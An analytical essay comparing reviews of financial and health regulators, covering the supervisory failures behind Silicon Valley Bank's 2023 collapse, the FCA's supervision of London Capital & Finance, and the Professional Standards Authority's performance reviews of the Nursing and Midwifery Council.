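Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, one of the Fed's twelve regional banks, supervised it together with a California state agency, under policies set by the Fed's Board of Governors in Washington. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Fed's Office of Inspector General (OIG), reports that the bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion by the end of 2021, as start-ups deposited the money they had raised. By the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

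SVB put much of this money into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities while interest rates were low. When rates rise, older securities lose market value because new ones pay more. A bank can leave such losses out of its profits if it intends to hold the securities until they mature, but it must count them if it has to sell. SVB's unrealised losses on these holdings grew from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, when its capital was $15.5 billion. SVB had also removed its hedges against rising rates because it expected rates to fall.

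On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2 billion in capital. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day. On the morning of 10 March, requests for another $100 billion were waiting when the state agency closed the bank. In May the FDIC estimated the loss to its fund at about $16.1 billion, more than 300 times the threshold for a review.

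### What the supervisors did

The inspector general's staff examined the supervision of SVB from January 2018 to its collapse. They interviewed 25 Fed officials and employees and read the examiners' working papers.

The San Francisco Fed had been diligent, judged by its outputs. It had carried out five full examinations or ratings assessments of SVB, five of its parent company and more than 30 narrower ones. It had also met the Fed's rules on how often to examine. Federal Reserve staff counted 54 formal findings that supervisors had issued to SVB and its parent from 2019 onwards, 31 of which were still open at the end of 2022. A review in 2021 that checked whether examinations were on schedule would have found little to criticize.

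The supervisors' ratings are harder to defend. American supervisors rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, then give it an overall rating. Liquidity is the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it, and sensitivity to market risk includes its exposure to interest rate changes.

| Date of report | Overall | Management | Liquidity | Sensitivity to market risk |
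|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| April 2020 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| May 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| August 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The inspector general identified several times when supervisors could have been firmer. In March 2019 examiners told SVB to manage its liquidity risk better, but in the same report gave its liquidity the best rating because the bank had ample sources of funds. In February 2021, after a bad review of the bank's technology, examiners planned to lower its management rating and draw up a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that commits a bank to fix its problems. After consulting the Board and the state agency, they decided to monitor the bank's progress instead.

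That autumn a new team of examiners proposed a lower liquidity rating. The previous team had given SVB good ratings only four months earlier, so officials wanted more evidence and put off the decision for six months. The downgrade came in August 2022.

By then, a separate group at the Board that monitors banks' finances had named SVB as one of the banks with the largest unrealised losses. The examiners nevertheless wrote to SVB in August that its large holdings of cash and securities reduced some of the risks of its rapid growth. In November they found that its models of interest rate risk were unreliable. They planned to lower its rating for sensitivity to market risk in early 2023, but did not tell the bank. They also scheduled a review of the risk itself for May 2023, but SVB collapsed in March. It therefore failed with an overall rating of 3, which by definition describes a bank that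 is unlikely to fail.

The inspector general acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight, and experiments show that hindsight distorts such judgements. But much of the criticism rests on what Fed staff wrote at the time. Examiners had proposed the downgrades and colleagues had flagged the losses months before the bank failed.

### Three findings and seven recommendations

The first finding was that the Fed's supervision did not keep up with SVB's growth. Until 2021 SVB belonged to a group of regional banks with assets between $10 billion and $100 billion, and examiners treated the largest much like the smallest. A computer model recommended how many hours to spend on each bank and each type of risk. Fed staff told the inspector general that it had been designed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. For SVB, it recommended 50 hours on liquidity in 2019 and thousands on credit risk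 (the risk that borrowers don't repay), although credit risk did not cause SVB's failure. One employee of a regional Fed bank called the recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff". The examiners spent more time on SVB than the model recommended, but their total hours fell between 2018 and 2020 as the bank grew.

The second finding concerned the 2021 handover of SVB from the regional team to the Fed's large-bank supervisors. SVB's assets passed $100 billion in December 2020 and were clearly going to keep growing, but the new team was not fully staffed until August 2022. SVB was the first bank to move between the two groups since the Fed introduced tougher standards for large banks, and the Fed had no guidance on how to manage the change. Officials also worried about appearing to impose those standards too early.

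According to the third finding, the large-bank team did not examine closely enough how rising interest rates were affecting SVB's securities. The team focused on the bank's risk management, including its committees, controls and internal audit, and focused less on its finances.

The first and third findings describe opposite mistakes. The regional examiners saw healthy finances and were too relaxed about weak risk management, and their successors focused on the weak risk management while the finances deteriorated. In May 2023 a witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to resemble management consulting. He wanted examiners to focus on the core risks that can cause a bank to fail, and doubted that "tougher" supervision or more rules would be enough. The third finding supports him, but the first warns against paying too little attention to risk management.

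The inspector general made seven recommendations to the Fed. Three were to reconsider how it supervises regional banks, including its use of the model, and one was to have a proper procedure for handing over a growing bank. The other three, on large banks, were to make sure that examiners use internal warnings, plan their work around the most important risks, and look at finances as well as risk management.

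The Fed agreed with all seven recommendations and promised to finish the work by 31 December 2024. The inspector general committed to checking that it did. Most were for the Fed to assess something, plan better or write guidance, so the Fed could complete them without any examiner acting sooner on a troubled bank. None dealt directly with the habit of postponing a downgrade until the evidence was overwhelming.

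The inspector general also reported that SVB's chief executive had sat on the board of directors of the San Francisco Fed. Fed officials considered removing him when his bank's ratings were about to fall, but kept him because his departure might have alerted the market. The inspector general heard of no case in which he had influenced supervision, but concluded that his position created the appearance of a conflict of interest.

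### The Fed's own account

Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision since July 2022, ordered an internal review three days after SVB closed. Fed staff who had not directly supervised SVB wrote the resulting report, usually called the Barr report, in under seven weeks and with full access to the records, according to its *Preface* (Federal Reserve, 2023). The Fed also published many supervisory documents that it normally keeps secret.

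The Federal Reserve's assessment of its own supervision was harsh. In his cover letter (Federal Reserve, 2023), Barr called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement by the bank" and admitted that his supervisors had not been forceful enough. His staff described their approach as too deliberative, with too much emphasis on consensus and on gathering more evidence. According to the Barr report's executive summary, the memorandum of understanding meant to make SVB fix its problems in 2022 took more than seven months to prepare, and SVB failed before receiving it.

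The Barr report and the inspector general's review agree on most of what the supervisors did wrong, but differ more on how much to blame the rules and policies the supervisors worked under.

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which tougher standards automatically apply to a bank's parent company from $50 billion to $250 billion. It let the Fed decide what to require of companies between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 the Fed chose lighter requirements for many of them, a policy known as tailoring. SVB had already begun talking to examiners about preparing for the tougher standards. After the change, it did not have to meet any of them until its assets passed $100 billion.

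The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the Barr report treat the effects of tailoring and a shift in supervisory policy as one of four main conclusions. Tailoring lowered the capital and liquidity that SVB had to hold. In the same period, the Fed put more emphasis on reducing the burden on banks and expected supervisors to have stronger proof before they acted, which in some cases made them slower and more reluctant to press a problem. Barr's staff wrote that tougher requirements might not have saved SVB but would probably have made it more resilient.

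The inspector general's review lists the 2018 law and the 2019 rule first among the reasons supervision failed to keep up with SVB's growth. One Board official told the inspector general's staff that the Board had understood the law as a message to reduce the burden of regulation and supervision.

The inspector general's review mentions a possible fault in the rules but does not say whether tougher capital and liquidity requirements would have helped. It attributes the failure to the bank's own decisions and to market events, and does not list looser rules among the causes. All seven recommendations went to the Fed's director of supervision and concerned how examiners work. The review has this focus because section 38(k) tasks the inspector general with reviewing the agency's supervision.

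The claim about supervisory policy is the hardest part of the Barr report to check. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with Fed staff, and bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* notes that the Fed did not publish the transcripts. Outsiders can't easily judge whether an examiner held back because of pressure from above or for some other reason. Financial Advisor's *Fed Bosses Steered Examiners Away From Probing Problems Like SVB* reports that Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, denied to Bloomberg that he had weakened supervisory guidance. Barr's staff conceded that the root cause of the delays was hard to determine.

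Barr was also not a neutral judge. The policies he criticised predated him, and his conclusion supported a return to tougher rules. But he also criticised his own period in office, since some of the worst delays came in the second half of 2022.

A March 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office focused on the need for supervisors to escalate their actions sooner, according to Rosengren and Comati, who published their own study of the failure through MIT's business school. A second report from the office covered the six months before SVB and another bank, Signature, failed. All three government reviewers agree that supervisors escalated too slowly, and that conclusion doesn't depend on whose policies were to blame.

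### Another review, three years later

Michelle Bowman, a member of the Fed's Board who had voted for the 2019 rule, said in October 2023 that the Fed's internal reviews had "not reached entirely consistent conclusions" and called for an independent one, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). She later succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, and by March 2026 the Fed had hired an outside firm, Starling, to conduct the review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the Barr review as hurried and limited in scope, and says the new one is not meant to assign blame.

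On 18 September 2026, Bowman announced the first findings in a speech in London. They cover three main points, as set out in The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*:

- Supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022 and did not act promptly.
- A long-standing culture of risk aversion made staff afraid to act unless they were certain of being right, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide.
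- Neither the tailoring policy nor any directive from Quarles caused the delays.

The first two largely repeat what Barr's staff found, while the third at least partly contradicts those findings. One argument for the third, in NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), is that Quarles left the post in October 2021, before the weaknesses became most apparent. This is a fair point about direct orders, but a policy can affect how people work long after its author leaves. The inspector general also found missed opportunities in 2019 and early 2021, when Quarles was still in charge. Even if tailoring did not slow the supervisors in 2022, it could still have left SVB with too little capital and liquidity, which is a separate part of Barr's argument.

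Starling's independence is also open to question. Starling (2026) said in a press release that it sells tools for detecting cultural risks in organisations, so it had a commercial interest in finding that culture was the problem. Barr's staff had no such interest and described much the same culture, which makes this finding more credible. In a June 2026 letter to Bowman, senators on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) alleged that Starling was closely connected to Quarles. If they are right, the finding that clears him deserves particular caution. The evidence was also incomplete, because several former Fed employees refused to speak to Starling, though several of SVB's independent directors did, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*.

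In July another letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked the Fed's inspector general to consider whether the Fed's new review was a waste of public money, since at least three government reviews had already covered the failure. The inspector general had previously reviewed the Fed's supervision of SVB. Senator Elizabeth Warren said after Bowman's speech that the findings appeared to "rewrite history".

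The Fed had not released Starling's full report when Bowman spoke. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, described the early material as an assessment of the three earlier government reviews. The Barr report came with many of its underlying documents, so it carries more weight than the claim that tailoring played no part in the delays, at least until the evidence for that claim is public.

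Bowman also announced remedies, including monthly reports that take examiners' unresolved concerns directly to senior supervisors. The Fed had promised to carry out the 2023 recommendations by the end of 2024. Whatever it had completed by then, almost two years later Bowman, its head of supervision, still thought that warnings needed to reach senior supervisors faster.

Each vice chair's review supports that vice chair's view of the rules. Barr favoured tougher rules, and his staff found that looser ones had contributed to the bank's failure. Bowman had voted for the looser rules, and the firm that the Fed hired under her found that they had not caused the delays. This is a problem even if both reviews were honest, because whoever commissions a review can choose its questions and the people who answer them. The inspector general had less freedom because the law set in advance what would trigger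 a review and which questions it had to answer.

### Only failures get a review

The fixed trigger has its own drawback, because it selects cases by their outcome. Suppose supervisors are slow to act at 20 banks and quick at 80, and one of the 20 fails. A reviewer who studies only that bank will find slow supervision and will probably blame it, even though the other 19 banks with slow supervisors survived. To find out how much slowness matters, the reviewer would need to compare failure rates under slow and quick supervision, which can't be calculated from the file on one failed bank.

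Rising interest rates hurt other banks too. The Fed's June 2022 list of banks with large unrealised losses included some with higher losses relative to their capital than SVB, according to the Fed's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Barr report. Those banks would have been useful comparisons. If their examiners had been just as slow, SVB's concentrated and mostly uninsured deposits would look more important than its supervisors' delays. If the examiners had instead pushed those banks to reduce their losses or line up emergency funding, other supervisors could learn how they did it.

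Barr's staff did make one comparison of this kind, finding that SVB had about three times as many open supervisory findings as similar banks, which suggests that its examiners had noticed it was unusual. They also looked for wider lessons in the Fed's evaluation of its supervision after the 2008 crisis, but the Fed presents these as lessons from earlier bank failures, so they have the same problem.

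Studying only failures also biases the conclusions, because a reviewer who starts from a collapsed bank will usually find that supervisors were too slow or too lenient. No law requires a review when examiners wrongly downgrade a sound bank and it lends less as a result. The policy of demanding stronger evidence, which Barr's staff criticised, was partly meant to treat banks fairly. Any benefits would have appeared at banks that no inspector general reviewed.

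The trigger can also miss bad supervision, because it depends on the loss to the insurance fund, not the quality of supervision. On the day SVB announced its losses, Silvergate, a California bank, said it would close voluntarily. If such a bank repays its depositors, the fund loses nothing and section 38(k) requires no review, however poor the supervision was. An inspector general can still choose to review such a case, or a bank that came through the same shock unharmed.

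## The British inquiry into the supervision of London Capital & Finance

In the United States, a bank failure leads to a material loss review if the loss exceeds a set amount. British law sets no such threshold, so whether a review takes place depends on judgement, beginning with that of the regulator itself.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises, among other things, how British financial firms treat their customers. Section 73 of the *Financial Services Act 2012* requires it to investigate itself and report to the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, when two conditions appear to be met. The first is that events at a regulated firm or fund point to a significant failure to protect consumers, or to significant actual or potential harm to competition or the integrity of the financial system. The second is that those events might not have happened, or might have done less damage,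 without a serious failure in the regulatory system or the way it was run. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, has a similar duty tied to its own objectives, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The weakness is that the FCA decides whether the conditions are met. COVER's *FCA sets out steps for 'when things go badly wrong'* quotes the FCA's policy that a wrong judgement need not be a regulatory failure if staff followed the proper approach, judged without hindsight. That policy is sensible, but a regulator applying it to itself has a reason to be lenient.

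According to its policy on such investigations, the FCA must also investigate when the Treasury considers that to be in the public interest.

### A regulated firm with an unregulated business

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold bonds to the public, promising interest of up to 8% a year, and said it lent the money to businesses. It collapsed in January 2019. The *Report of the Independent Investigation* (Gloster 2020) gives the fullest account of how the FCA supervised LCF. It was written by Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge.

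LCF had raised more than £237 million from 11,625 bondholders. In February 2020 the firm's administrators estimated that bondholders might recover as little as 25% of their money, which would mean a loss of about £178 million before any compensation. The administrators had earlier reported "highly suspicious transactions" that left large sums of bondholders' money with a small group of connected people.

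LCF raised its money by issuing its own bonds, which a company can do without FCA authorisation. The FCA had authorised LCF for other activities, at first mainly credit broking. In October 2016 LCF told the FCA that its regulated business had earned £0 in both 2015 and 2016. The authorisation still helped LCF advertise its bonds, and many bondholders told Gloster they would not have invested without it.

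From November 2017 LCF also offered the bonds as Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs), whose returns are tax-free, and sales rose significantly. The bonds did not qualify as ISAs, but the tax authority, which had approved LCF as an ISA manager, did not check individual products. The FCA did not check them either, because ISA rules were outside its remit.

### A question that could be answered

In March 2019 the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA's board to consider an investigation. Nine days later the board's non-executive directors agreed to invite the Treasury to order one. The Treasury ordered it in May, and in July the FCA appointed Gloster with the Treasury's approval.

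The *Financial Services Act 2012* gives the FCA the general aim of making financial markets function well, and three more specific objectives: protecting consumers, protecting the integrity of the financial system and promoting competition. It would be very hard to say whether the FCA had met such objectives across tens of thousands of firms. The Treasury instead asked about one firm between April 2014 and January 2019. Had the FCA done its job with LCF in a way that "enabled it to effectively fulfil its statutory objectives"? It then broke this down:

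- Did the permissions that the FCA gave LCF suit the firm's business?
- Did the FCA adequately supervise LCF's compliance with its rules and policies?
- Did it have appropriate rules and policies on LCF's advertising?
- Did it have appropriate policies for handling information from outsiders, did it receive any about LCF, and did it apply the policies properly?

Gloster could also consider anything else relevant to the main question. She could answer all of this from files and interviews, without estimating how much less bondholders would have lost under better supervision. The FCA argued that bondholders were entitled to compensation only if they could show that its failings had caused their losses. Gloster did not necessarily agree, but left the question to whoever decided on compensation. She said only that it was at least possible that earlier action would have reduced the sums invested.

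Her team reviewed more than 45,000 FCA documents and interviewed 33 people. She had no power to compel anyone to attend, but nobody refused. The FCA was so slow to produce documents that she had to move her deadline from July to November 2020. About 3,500 arrived in the week after her original deadline. She did not think the FCA had delayed deliberately, but the delays raised serious doubts about its technology, which also mattered in the LCF case.

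### What the FCA knew

One member of the public rang the FCA's contact centre at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018. The caller suspected a "pyramid scam", partly because LCF claimed to have lent to 160 companies but its accounts suggested that it had lent mainly to one, which had connections to LCF. The contact centre passed three of the calls to supervisors. One led to a letter about LCF's advertising, and supervisors closed the other two without action.

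In January 2017 the FCA received a copy of an anonymous letter to the Metropolitan Police. The letter alleged that "London Capital and Finance Group" had raised £30 million and "lent" it to related companies. After contacting the police, FCA staff closed the case because they believed the letter was about a different firm. The FCA could not show Gloster exactly what the police had said.

The letter had also reached the FCA official considering LCF's application for wider permissions, including some that would let it advise on investments. The official approved the application in June 2017 and later told Gloster's team that allegations of fraud were "principally a matter for the police".

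The FCA team that checks financial advertising raised concerns about LCF's promotions six times between January 2016 and August 2017. After the first letter, LCF replaced the words "Protection 100%" on its website with "Assets secured". The team dealt with each breach separately and never asked what kind of firm kept committing them. The FCA had been able to ban misleading promotions since 2012, but it first used that power in December 2018, against LCF.

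Inadequate training explains some of this. The official who approved the 2017 application had no accountancy qualification and had learned to read company accounts mostly on the job. The official noticed several odd things about LCF's finances but did not conclude that anything was fundamentally wrong. In September 2018 a different team, which included a qualified accountant, read a draft prospectus from LCF and was alarmed. LCF's high-risk loans had grown from £10 million in 2016 to £50 million in 2017, yet it had written off no bad debts. The comparison isn't perfect because LCF was much larger by then, but it suggests that someone with the right training could have spotted the problem earlier.

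Even well-trained staff would have struggled with the FCA's internal policies. Contact centre guidance did not make clear whether to pass on allegations of fraud in the unregulated part of an authorised firm's business. Some call handlers reassured callers that LCF's bonds were reputable because the FCA had authorised the firm. A few wrongly said that the industry-funded compensation scheme covered the bonds. When one allegation reached supervisors in July 2018, they recorded that it concerned LCF's "unregulated activities" and was "within risk tolerance".

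Senior managers at the FCA understood the danger better than the staff who dealt with LCF. They discussed "halo risk" in their papers, meaning the risk that people would assume the FCA watched everything an authorised firm did. In 2017 the FCA said publicly that it was more likely to act on unregulated business that was fraudulent or closely linked to regulated business. Gloster concluded that this thinking had not reached those staff.

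Poor records further weakened the FCA's supervision of LCF. The FCA had previously investigated two other firms involving a person connected with LCF, but had not logged that person in its central intelligence system. An error in another database then kept LCF from being moved to the correct supervisory team, which had already been working on one of those firms. The FCA admitted to Gloster that correct referrals could have triggered a review.

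The FCA eventually acted partly by luck, after a member of its intelligence team "stumbled across" information about LCF in October 2018 while looking into another firm. The FCA made an unannounced visit to LCF on 10 December and ordered it to withdraw its advertising. LCF had recently told the FCA that it was taking in £10 million to £15 million a month. At that rate, investors would have put in roughly £20 million between 18 October, when the intelligence reached supervisors, and the visit. Gloster accepted that the visit took planning and raised safety concerns, but she did not think these wholly excused the delay. Here she did conclude that faster action in late 2018 would have kept some investors' money out of LCF.

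### The verdict

Gloster concluded that the FCA had not carried out its functions regarding LCF in a way that allowed it to meet its statutory objectives effectively. She said this was because staff paid too little attention to unregulated business, looked at each problem in isolation, and lacked the training to recognise signs of fraud in a firm's finances.

The FCA objected that she had used hindsight inappropriately. She replied that she had judged its actions by what it knew, or should have known, at the time. The calls, the letter and LCF's own filings support her, since they all predate the collapse.

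The FCA's argument about resources is harder to dismiss. In April 2014 it had taken over the regulation of about 50,000 consumer credit firms from another agency, and it had to choose which risks to pursue. Gloster accepted this but did not examine whether it had chosen well, because that would have meant reviewing all its work. Her report therefore does not show how many other firms with similar warnings against them also needed the FCA's attention. She answered that LCF was an extreme case and that many of the failures would have taken few resources to avoid. This is convincing for the 2017 application, since an official was already studying LCF in detail and had the letter.

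It is less clear that the FCA could have found LCF without such prompts. Its executive committee had known since at least 2015 that its supervision of small firms was inadequate, and a programme to fix this took until November 2018. Gloster thought managers should have looked for stopgaps, such as searching the FCA's data for firms with repeated advertising breaches, or with many worried callers and no regulated income. But she conceded this might not have identified LCF.

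### The dispute over naming Andrew Bailey

Andrew Bailey was chief executive of the FCA from 2016 to 2020 and had become governor of the Bank of England by the time Gloster finished her inquiry. She held the executive directors of supervision, and ultimately the executive committee and the chief executive, responsible for their staff's failure to consider the risks of LCF's unregulated business. People she criticised could comment on a draft, and Bailey's representatives asked her to delete references to "responsibility" resting with identifiable individuals.

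They argued that the word was ambiguous, that the Treasury had asked about the FCA as an organisation, and that such inquiries normally look for institutional lessons. They also argued that naming people added nothing to the findings. Megan Butler, one of the executive directors, argued through her representatives that criticising managers who had been recruited to fix problems would discourage others from taking difficult public jobs.

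These requests disappointed Gloster. The FCA expects senior people at the firms it regulates to take responsibility for failures, and in 2016 it had published a document applying similar principles to its own managers. The agreed protocol for her investigation also said that staff at director level and above should be publicly accountable for the FCA's performance. She quoted the Treasury Committee, which had criticised an earlier inquiry into the FCA for blaming the regulator's board and executive committee only collectively.

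Gloster had the stronger argument about her remit, but Bailey had a reasonable point that the word "responsible" was ambiguous. She used it to mean that a manager was ultimately accountable for an area of work. She did not find that any manager knew of a particular problem or failed to take reasonable steps, and said she had not examined the evidence needed to decide that. Readers could easily miss this distinction. City AM's *FCA failed to properly regulate London Capital & Finance, inquiry finds* said that the inquiry "singles out" Bailey. The Treasury Committee later held its own inquiry into the FCA's regulation of LCF.

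### Apology, reforms and compensation

Charles Randell, the FCA's chair, said he was "profoundly sorry" for its mistakes, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *FCA apologises for failure to protect LCF investors* (2020). Gloster made 13 recommendations. MoneyAge's *Independent investigation into the FCA’s regulation and supervision of LCF published* reported that the FCA accepted the nine addressed to it and the government accepted the other four.

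The nine recommendations for the FCA included clear instructions for call handlers, training in reading accounts, and a single system that would hold all the information about a firm and alert supervisors to warning signs. It is easy to check whether the contact centre has new instructions, but much harder to tell whether supervisors now look at a firm as a whole. The FCA's record also gave reason for caution, because in June 2018 it had begun a risk assessment of the group of firms to which it had assigned LCF, and more than two years later it still had not finished. Gloster's investigation closed after she reported, so unlike an American inspector general, she had no continuing office from which to check progress.

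Gloster's four recommendations to the government concerned gaps in the law and the breadth of the FCA's remit. In 2021 the Treasury consulted on regulating the issue of bonds like LCF's. In November 2019 the FCA had already banned regulated firms, at first temporarily, from promoting such products to ordinary investors. People in the industry told Gloster that the ban had pushed some sales to unregulated firms, but she did not investigate the claim.

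The government also set up a compensation scheme that paid eligible bondholders 80% of what they had invested, up to £68,000. Gloster had mostly not determined how much of the loss better supervision would have prevented. Because the scheme paid a flat percentage, the government did not have to work that out for each bondholder.

### A meeting with the minister

The Treasury's routine check on the same regulators is much lighter. The Treasury holds performance review meetings with their heads and publishes a record. According to CMS's *HMT: Record of PRA performance review meeting* (2026), Lucy Rigby, the Treasury minister responsible for financial services, held one with Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, on 20 January 2026.

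A minister can hold such a meeting every year with little effort, without waiting for a firm to collapse. But the minister depends heavily on what the head of the regulator knows and chooses to mention. Most of the calls about LCF never got beyond the contact centre, so a minister who met the FCA's chief executive in 2017 would probably not have learned about the case. If the minister had asked, the meeting might have revealed the wider weakness in the supervision of small firms, which the executive committee already knew about.

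## Regular checks on British health regulators, and what they missed at the nursing regulator

Britain's Professional Standards Authority (PSA), an independent body accountable to Parliament, reviews ten regulators of health and care professionals every year, far more thoroughly than a minister can in a meeting. The PSA had been doing a similar job for years before Australia created the FRAA, which has called its own mandate globally unique.

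The ten health regulators are safety regulators because they decide who may treat patients. To work in the UK, nurses and midwives must be on the register of the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), which listed 867,265 people at the end of 2025. The NMC also approves training courses and investigates complaints, a process it calls fitness to practise. When someone reports that a nurse is dangerous or dishonest, NMC staff screen the complaint to decide whether to investigate. After an investigation, case examiners decide whether there is a case to answer, and a panel may then hold a hearing and strike the nurse off. A mistake at any stage can leave a dangerous nurse at work or keep a blameless one under suspicion for years.

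### How the PSA reviews a regulator

The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) must by law tell Parliament each year how far each regulator has complied with its duty to promote the public's health, safety and well-being. That duty is too general to check directly, so the PSA has set out good regulation in 18 published Standards. Five are general, two cover guidance for professionals, two cover education, four cover registration and five cover fitness to practise. Standard 15, for example, requires a regulator to investigate cases fairly, with enough evidence, and as quickly as fairness allows.

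According to the Professional Standards Authority's *Our performance reviews*, PSA staff then read what the regulator publishes, study its data, check its public register, review its fitness-to-practise decisions and collect feedback from people who have dealt with it. They judge each Standard met or not met and publish a report with their reasons. "Met" means the evidence they saw satisfied them that the regulator performs well in that area. If the results are worrying, the PSA can write to the health secretary and the Health and Social Care Committee in Parliament.

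The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) used to carry out a similar review every year. In 2021/22 it moved to a three-year cycle, with an intensive "periodic review" in one year and shorter monitoring reports in the other two. When the PSA consulted on the change, most regulators thought a review every five years would be reasonable, but other organisations thought that was too infrequent (*How we approach the performance review process*, 2021).

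Unlike the FRAA, the PSA can appeal to the courts if it thinks a panel's sanction is too weak to protect the public. It brought 23 such appeals against NMC decisions between July 2023 and December 2024. Of the 20 that had concluded, the parties settled 17, the court upheld two and the PSA withdrew one. The power covers only the outcomes of hearings, so the PSA cannot use it when the NMC closes a serious case at screening.

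### The NMC's scores

The table shows how many Standards the NMC met in each group. It starts in 2020/21 because the Professional Standards Authority began using revised Standards in 2020, which makes earlier totals hard to compare.

| Review | General (5) | Guidance (2) | Education (2) | Registration (4) | Fitness to practise (5) | Total (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
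| 2021/22 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| 2022/23 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| 2023/24 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 2024/25 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

For three years the NMC looked slightly better than its peers. The Professional Standards Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021/22* says that all the regulators met an average of 90% of the Standards, while the NMC met 94%. Each year it missed only Standard 15, because its cases took too long.

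Standard 15 covers much of the NMC's most important work, but it counts for no more in the total than Standard 1, which is about publishing accurate and accessible information. By March 2023 the NMC had 5,577 open cases, and 729 cases had been open for three years or more, up from 517 a year earlier. The PSA wrote to the health secretary to warn about this in September 2022 and reported the problem again after each later review, yet the NMC still fails Standard 15.

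### The midwives at Furness General Hospital

The PSA already knew how badly the NMC could handle cases. In 2017 the health secretary asked the PSA to examine the NMC's response to complaints about midwives at Furness General, a hospital in north-west England. An earlier inquiry had linked serious failures of care at the hospital to the deaths of three mothers and 16 babies between 2004 and 2012, and concluded that better care might have prevented 13 of them.

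Staff at the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) examined 51 case files and spoke to families, police and one of the midwives for the *Lessons Learned Review* (2018). The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) had received the first complaint in February 2009 and did not finish the last case until 2017. The PSA concluded that the NMC's handling of the cases before 2014 was "frequently incompetent". NMC staff had kept poor records, failed to analyse cases properly and not taken the families' information seriously. At least one death and two other incidents occurred under the care of midwives whom the NMC was already investigating, although the PSA did not know whether faster action would have prevented them.

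The review also found that NMC staff had exchanged disrespectful emails about a bereaved father who had complained, and that the NMC left these out when he asked for the information it held on him. The NMC had also commissioned a senior barrister to report on the cases, and it refused to disclose the report. When the review came out, the Professional Standards Authority (2018) said the NMC was improving but needed a more respectful and open culture.

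The PSA had identified culture as a problem by 2018, but the revised Standards it adopted two years later still included no standard on a regulator's internal culture.

### What the staff said

The PSA's 2022/23 report, published in September 2023, found that the NMC had met 17 of 18 Standards. The next month a whistleblower alleged that the NMC's internal culture and its rush to clear the backlog were causing it to mishandle cases. The NMC commissioned three independent reviews, one of them led by Nazir Afzal, a former chief prosecutor, with the consultancy Rise Associates.

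The Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Independent Culture Review* (2024) draws on a survey of 1,044 of just over 1,250 employees, and on more than 200 hours of interviews. More than half the staff said their managers treated them positively. But over 40% had witnessed or experienced "micro-aggressions" in the past year, and many described bullying, racism and fear of speaking up.

Some of the testimony concerned patient safety. Staff said that screeners closed serious cases because the alleged misconduct had happened in a nurse's private life. In one case, a nurse was accused of raping a colleague and sexually assaulting patients. Screeners closed the case because the alleged rape followed a social event and the alleged assault on a patient took place outside a hospital. The NMC struck the nurse off in 2024, seven years after the first complaints.

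Afzal's team did not examine case files, so its report can't show how often this happened. Ijeoma Omambala, a senior barrister, led a separate review, published in September 2025, that checked the files of the whistleblower's cases. It found no fault with how the NMC handled cases involving allegations of racism. But it found that staff were right about private-life cases, the subject of the most serious complaint about casework. The NMC's guidance was unclear, and its staff often applied it too restrictively.

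### Why the scores stayed high

The simplest explanation for what the checks missed is that the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) wasn't looking at culture. The PSA said in *PSA responds to publication of Independent Culture Review of the NMC* (2024) that its Standards focused on the regulators' key functions and general matters such as equality and consultation. It promised to consider adding internal culture, leadership and governance, and to rethink its evidence and process so that it could identify such problems earlier.

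Even where a Standard touched on culture, a regulator could easily get credit for paperwork. The Professional Standards Authority's *Nursing and Midwifery Council Performance Review 2023/24* fails the NMC on equality and diversity because of what Afzal's team had heard, but it also commends as good practice the NMC's toolkit for assessing how its policies affect different groups.

The PSA also heard from different people. Its published list of evidence includes feedback from people who have dealt with a regulator, but does not mention the regulator's own staff. The organisations that responded praised the NMC for consulting them well, which was probably true, but they did not see how screeners closed cases. In Australia, by contrast, ASIC's staff gave the flattering answers and outsiders were critical, so a reviewer who asks only one group can't know which way its answers are biased.

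The PSA audited 40 case files for the 2023/24 review. It had no concerns about the outcome in 90% of them, so it passed the NMC on the quality of its decisions (Standard 16), though it called the judgement "finely balanced". Reading files gives better evidence than collecting second-hand accounts, so the PSA's reasoning was sound in principle, but only 18 of the 40 cases were at the screening stage. If screeners wrongly closed one case in 50, that would be about 115 of the 5,774 referrals the NMC received in the year to March 2024. A random sample of 18 would contain none of these about 70% of the time.

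In three of the 18 screening cases it audited, the PSA thought staff had lacked the information to make a reasonable decision. One concerned an allegation of domestic violence, the kind of private-life case that worried the NMC's staff. The NMC reopened that case and one other, sought more information and closed both again.

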